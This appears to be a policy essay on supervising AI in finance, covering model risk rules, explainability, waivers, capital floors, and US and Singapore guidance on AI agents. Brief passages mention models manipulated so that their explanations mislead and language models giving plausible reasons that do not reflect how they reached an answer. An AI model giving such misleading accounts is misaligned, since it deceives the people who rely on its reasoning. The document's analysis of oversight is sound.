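A bank following Practice 5, on assessing each use of AI, would reassess the chatbot when its job changed. Firms should assess a use at the start, at regular intervals, and whenever something important changes, such as a decision to extend it to critical operations. The practice also separates materiality from risk, which Prenio and Yong's scheme does not clearly do. Materiality here is how important the use is to the firm's viability, critical operations and legal obligations, while risk is the harm the system could cause. An agent with a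 trivial task may still have access to sensitive data or important computer systems. The chatbot might therefore be risky before it makes any loans, if the bank has already connected it to customers' accounts.

Practice 10, on human oversight, calls for overseers with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The need for an incentive bears directly on Prenio and Yong's concern about deference. The Financial Stability Board suggests judging reviewers by the quality of their decisions. It also suggests that firms record when staff overrule the AI, and investigate reviewers who approve everything or whose repeated overrides suggest a wider problem. By 2026, advice on AI had come to include tracking overrides, which Prenio and Yong had associated with traditional models.

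For agents, the consultation suggests limiting what the system can do so that people don't have to watch everything it does. The bank could let the chatbot gather documents freely but forbid it to change a customer's address, require a person's approval for loans above a set amount, and deny it direct access to the payment system. The bank would also log the chatbot's intermediate steps and the data it used, and staff could shut it down. Most small loans would go through without a reviewer. Given the trade-off with automation, this is more useful than choosing between reviewing every loan and reviewing none, but somebody still has to set the amount, and the consultation does not suggest one.

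The consultation also accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring as the number of systems grows, while the firm and its staff remain accountable. This saves labour, but an officer who rarely questions the lending model may be no more willing to question the AI that monitors it.

Singapore has gone furthest towards turning proportionality into supervisory guidance for all its financial firms. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, but firms can tailor their approach to their own risks. They take effect on 7 October 2027, and firms may phase them in. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines*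 (2026), they also cover AI that a third party develops or runs, so they would apply to a chatbot that a bank buys.

Guidance specifically on agents is at an earlier stage, although DBS's chatbot was already paying out loans in 2024. In July 2026 the authority and a group of financial firms proposed a framework that could subject agents to more safety checks before they carry out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that the authority also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

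## Whether existing model risk rules are enough

Singapore wrote guidelines specifically on AI. Most financial authorities have not, and Crisanto and colleagues explain why they may not need to. As described earlier, they argue that AI makes familiar risks worse but does not currently seem to create new ones. They add that existing rules on governance, risk management and consumer protection already broadly cover these risks. They conclude cautiously that the need for separate and comprehensive AI rules in finance "could be arguable".

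Regulators also have practical reasons not to write new rules for AI. It is changing too fast to define well, which makes it hard to regulate. In an OECD survey of 49 jurisdictions in early 2024, most had no plans for new rules on AI in finance. But firms may hesitate to invest billions in systems that a later rule could ban.

Crisanto and colleagues then list areas where authorities may still need to clarify, revise or add to their rules. These are governance (including the role of human intervention), staff expertise, model risk, data, new kinds of lender and outside suppliers. The length of this list is hard to square with the view that existing rules are broadly adequate. In effect, they argue that authorities should repair the existing rules one area at a time rather than write a single AI rulebook.

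The step about existing rules is the weakest in the argument. A rule can formally cover a risk but be impossible to follow, or it can exist in only a few countries. With each paper, Prenio and his co-authors found more cases of both problems.

### Fairness and model changes

In 2021, Prenio and Yong found that existing standards fell short mainly on fairness. International insurance standards require insurers to treat customers fairly, but the banking standards have no equivalent. The closest requirement is that banks check whether the data behind their capital models are appropriate, which a supervisor could perhaps interpret broadly enough to cover discrimination.

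That leaves consumer law, which varies by country. US law bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex, religion and age, and the EU and South Africa have comparable protections. Elsewhere, consumer law may cover misleading advertising or abusive debt collection but not discrimination. A bank there could validate its lending model properly and still refuse a whole group of creditworthy applicants without breaking any rule that its financial supervisor enforces.

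Prenio and Yong suggest making non-discrimination an explicit legal objective, so that AI, traditional models and human lenders all have to meet the same standard. This is a good suggestion, and the gap it addresses is older than AI, since a prejudiced loan officer could benefit from it too. But it would not settle which differences in treatment are unfair, and some, such as lower premiums for careful drivers, are worth keeping. By 2024, Crisanto and colleagues counted fairness among the themes that financial regulation broadly covers, which seems to overstate the coverage in countries whose consumer law had not changed.

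A smaller gap concerns what counts as a "change" to a model. A firm usually needs new approval from its supervisor before it significantly changes a model it uses to calculate capital. This works when statisticians revise a formula every few years, but a machine-learning model may adjust itself whenever new data arrive. Prenio and Yong think it makes sense to seek approval only when the model's performance or outputs change significantly.

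Their test needs a fixed baseline. Suppose a model predicts that 5% of a bank's borrowers will default, and each weekly update lowers the figure by 0.05 percentage points. No single update looks significant, but after a year the prediction is 2.4%. To detect this shift, the bank would have to compare each version with the one its supervisor approved, not with last week's. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still found it unclear what counts as a change to an AI model.

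### Guidelines by country

Crisanto and colleagues divide countries into three groups. They recommend that the first group, which already has general rules on MRM (the governance and testing described earlier), define basic concepts such as explainability and advise firms on how to choose explanation methods and judge whether they work. The second group has rules only for models that serve a regulatory purpose, such as calculating capital, and the third just mentions models in its general rules on risk. Crisanto and colleagues suggest that the second and third groups consider new MRM rules for every type of model, including AI.

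The first group is small. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from five countries, although they left out authorities that had just copied the international standards on capital models.

| Country | Guideline reviewed | A provision that bears on explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Draft Guideline E-23 (2023) | Validation should ensure that the relevant people can understand the model |
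| Japan | Principles for model risk management (2021) | Validators of a bought model may have to rely on the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates | Model management standards (2022) | The methodology must be clear to everyone with a stake in the model |
| United Kingdom | Model risk management principles for banks (2023) | Lack of explainability makes a model count as more complex |
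| United States | Interagency guidance (2011) and an examiners' handbook (2021) | Staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when its results make no sense |

Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name. It is implicit in the rest, because nobody can document a model's logic or challenge its assumptions without some account of how it works.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its revised E-23 guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers AI and machine-learning models as well as traditional ones, which is close to what Crisanto and colleagues had recommended.

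### Why a strict reading rules out complex models

A validator has to judge whether a model's method is sound. If a credit score is a weighted sum, the validator can check whether the size and sign of the weight on existing debt make sense. The validator can't do the same with a deep neural network, because no single parameter stands for debt.

If a guideline requires the firm to explain how the model reached its result, and the supervisor takes that literally, the network fails the requirement however well it predicts. Prenio and Yong had already reported an extreme version from France, where the supervisor's strictest proposed standard would have required proof that an algorithm works correctly. In practice, this meant reviewing every line of source code and all the data, which some firms said was unachievable.

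Rating models by risk makes things worse. A neural network that decides on mortgages would be rated high for both complexity and importance, so the firm would have to work hardest to explain the model it is least able to explain, an irony that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note. This is awkward for firms but not obviously a mistake, since a supervisor might reasonably want more evidence about a mortgage model because nobody can see inside it. But the guidelines ask for a kind of evidence that firms can't produce for such a model.

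### Explanations after the fact

Firms try to work around this by probing a finished model from outside. One common method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 5% chance of default and one woman a 12% chance. SHAP splits the difference of seven percentage points, perhaps attributing four to her debts, two to her short credit history and one to her income. Another method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of her application, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model for applicants like her, but not necessarily for others.

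Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list several weaknesses of explanation methods. The explanation may not match what the model did. A tiny change in the application can produce a very different explanation. An explanation that holds for a sample of applicants may fail for the rest. There is also no accepted way to check whether an explanation is correct or complete.

The most worrying problem for a supervisor is that an explanation can be plausible but wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that someone can manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead. In the earlier postcode case, a lender could produce an explanation that attributed the refusals mostly to income while the model was relying on where people lived.

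Large language models pose a further problem because they can give fluent reasons for their answers that do not necessarily reflect how they reached them. A bank that files these reasons as documentation may therefore be keeping false records.

Crisanto and colleagues cite a European Banking Authority survey in which 40% of respondents used Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. Another 28% used enhanced reporting and documentation, 20% used graphical tools, and 8% used sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when an input does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think regulators may need to require several methods together. Comparing methods would help expose an unstable explanation, but they can all be wrong even when they agree.

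### Validating a bought model

Validation is harder still when the supplier keeps the code secret, and national guidelines handle this differently. The 2011 American guidance let banks rely more on sensitivity analysis and on benchmarking, which compares the model's results with those of another model. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. In the United Arab Emirates, firms must not consider a bought model fit for purpose unless they fully understand it.

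The Emirati rule gives firms a reason to demand more from suppliers, and it is the only one of the three that would stop a bank from using a model on trust. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that firms may never know how developers trained their large language models, or on what data. Read literally, the rule would exclude nearly every such model a bank could buy. The American and Japanese approach is easier to comply with, but it is least demanding of firms when suppliers disclose very little.

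### Waivers, safeguards and capital floors

Prenio's position on explainability changed most in the 2025 paper. In 2021, he and Yong had called transparent, explainable models the first step towards solving the other problems. They also reported the EU insurance authority's view that insurers should strive for explainable algorithms in high-impact uses, even if those algorithms perform somewhat worse. In the 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and their colleagues would sometimes accept less explainability in return for better performance.

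Under their proposal, firms would set explainability standards for each use, and developers would have to justify choosing a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones in varied scenarios. If the complex model still fell short on explainability, the supervisor could waive part of the standard, provided that the shortfall was limited and the model was "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional alternatives. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use was.

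In return, the firm would accept extra safeguards. It would monitor the model's outputs and test often whether its results are stable and repeatable, sometimes with outside testers. It might also need better data governance and more human oversight. Circuit breakers would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions. A lender might set one to trip if its approval rate jumped from 60% to 80% in a day. Where a failure could badly hurt customers or the firm, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

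How often a model would qualify for a waiver is uncertain. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the view of Canada's supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones. They also describe an option from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that avoids the need for a waiver in some cases. The insurer keeps a traditional model for its decisions and uses the complex one only to challenge and fine-tune it. This gives up some performance, but someone can still explain the result.

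Models that calculate regulatory capital are a harder case, because an error can leave the bank with too little capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex AI for only some types of risk and exposure, or applying a stricter output floor. An output floor limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below what the regulator's standard method would give. Basel III, the latest version of the international accord, sets the floor at 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets (loans and other assets adjusted for risk) calculated by the standard method.

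In this illustration, the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at £100 million, its AI model puts them at £50 million, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. The 85% floor is also invented, because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do not propose a figure.

| Rule | Risk-weighted assets that count | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| AI model with no floor | £50 million | £4.0 million |
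| Basel III floor of 72.5% | £72.5 million | £5.8 million |
| Stricter floor of 85% | £85 million | £6.8 million |
| Standard method | £100 million | £8.0 million |

With the stricter floor, the bank saves at most £1.2 million by using the model, but a badly wrong model can't cause much more damage than that. The bank still has some reason to develop a better model. But the Basel floor applies to the bank's total, so regulators would have to design a separate floor for the loans the AI model covers.

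### Overseeing a model that nobody can explain

A floor works even if no one understands the model. Human oversight depends on that understanding, yet the proposal relies on oversight to make up for missing explanations. An officer who cannot find out why the model refused an applicant would seem to have no grounds for disagreeing.

The Basel rules require a bank's credit estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch regulators, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, point out that an AI model sometimes produces an unintuitive estimate that turns out to be more accurate. An officer who overrode every surprising estimate would remove much of the benefit that justified the waiver, while one who accepted them all would add nothing. The officer needs to know which surprising estimates are errors, and the missing explanation would have helped with that.

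People can still oversee such a model. They can check an applicant's data, compare the model's refusals across groups, run a simpler model alongside it and investigate cases where the two disagree, or switch it off. Most of this is oversight by a human-on-the-loop, and it doesn't require anyone to follow the parameters. So people can probably oversee the model as a whole, but often can't oversee a single decision. A supervisor who grants a waiver on condition that an officer approves each result would get less protection than it appears.

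Monitoring is also limited by how long errors take to appear. A circuit breaker can catch a sudden jump in approvals, but borrowers may take years to default. In the meantime, a model could gradually become less accurate for a new kind of borrower and still pass every stability test.

A waiver also does little for people applying for credit or insurance. Crisanto and colleagues note that consumer protection rules generally require a firm to tell applicants the main reasons for refusing them, and a prudential supervisor's waiver would not obviously remove that duty. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues accept that the MRM guidelines do not explicitly cover what firms owe customers, and think the guidelines should.

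### The American revision of 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, the American guidance of 2011, with SR 26-2. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that scores loans, but it may not cover a chatbot that arranges them. Banks should use their general risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for anything excluded.

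For the models it does cover, SR 26-2 relaxes the strict reading. Validators may find interpretability measures or comparisons with other models more practical than evaluating a model's theory. This removes part of the obstacle that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues described, without a formal waiver or the safeguards they attached to one. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

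The new text offers little on fairness. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and it bases a model's materiality on how much business depends on it and what the bank uses it for. A small lending model that wrongly refused one group could count as immaterial if the bank lost little money. Discrimination law still applies, but the model guidance would give the bank no particular reason to check for discrimination.

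The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 2021 handbook in a parallel notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had used that handbook as an example of how to treat explainability, because it called for firms to decide how much explainability suited each use. In the notice, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

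The exclusion is evidence against the claim that existing rules already cover AI, since the agencies declined to apply their model rules to its newest forms. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must work out how to handle agentic AI for themselves.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now uses that term for AI, following an executive order. The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it can introduce, amplify or modify risks within the existing categories. This is close to Prenio's premise, although by saying "introduce" the OCC concedes a little more than he and his co-authors did. Examiners may judge a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority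 the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. By these criteria, a simple rules-based agent that can make payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework guides examiners and does not bind banks. It sets no supervisory expectations for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

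### The case for rules on AI

Opinion in the United States is divided over whether existing model risk rules are enough. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to check that AI systems operate safely. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, including many that are too small for SR 26-2.

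According to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, a group of attorneys general wants Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Six people familiar with the matter also told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks.

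Some of the best arguments for AI-specific rules come from Prenio's own papers. Firms told regulators in 2021 that high-level principles were not enough and that they wanted practical guidance. Technology companies and other non-bank lenders often use AI more heavily than banks do but may face different rules, so a better model risk management guideline for banks would not apply to them.

New York's financial regulator takes a narrower approach. Crisanto and colleagues report that insurers there may use AI to help decide whom to cover and at what price only if they can show that this causes no unfair or unlawful discrimination. The regulator sets out steps and quantitative measures for showing it. Insurers must produce the evidence before they use the system, so refused customers do not have to uncover discrimination themselves. The rule is specific to AI, but it addresses one known gap and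 leaves the other insurance rules unchanged.
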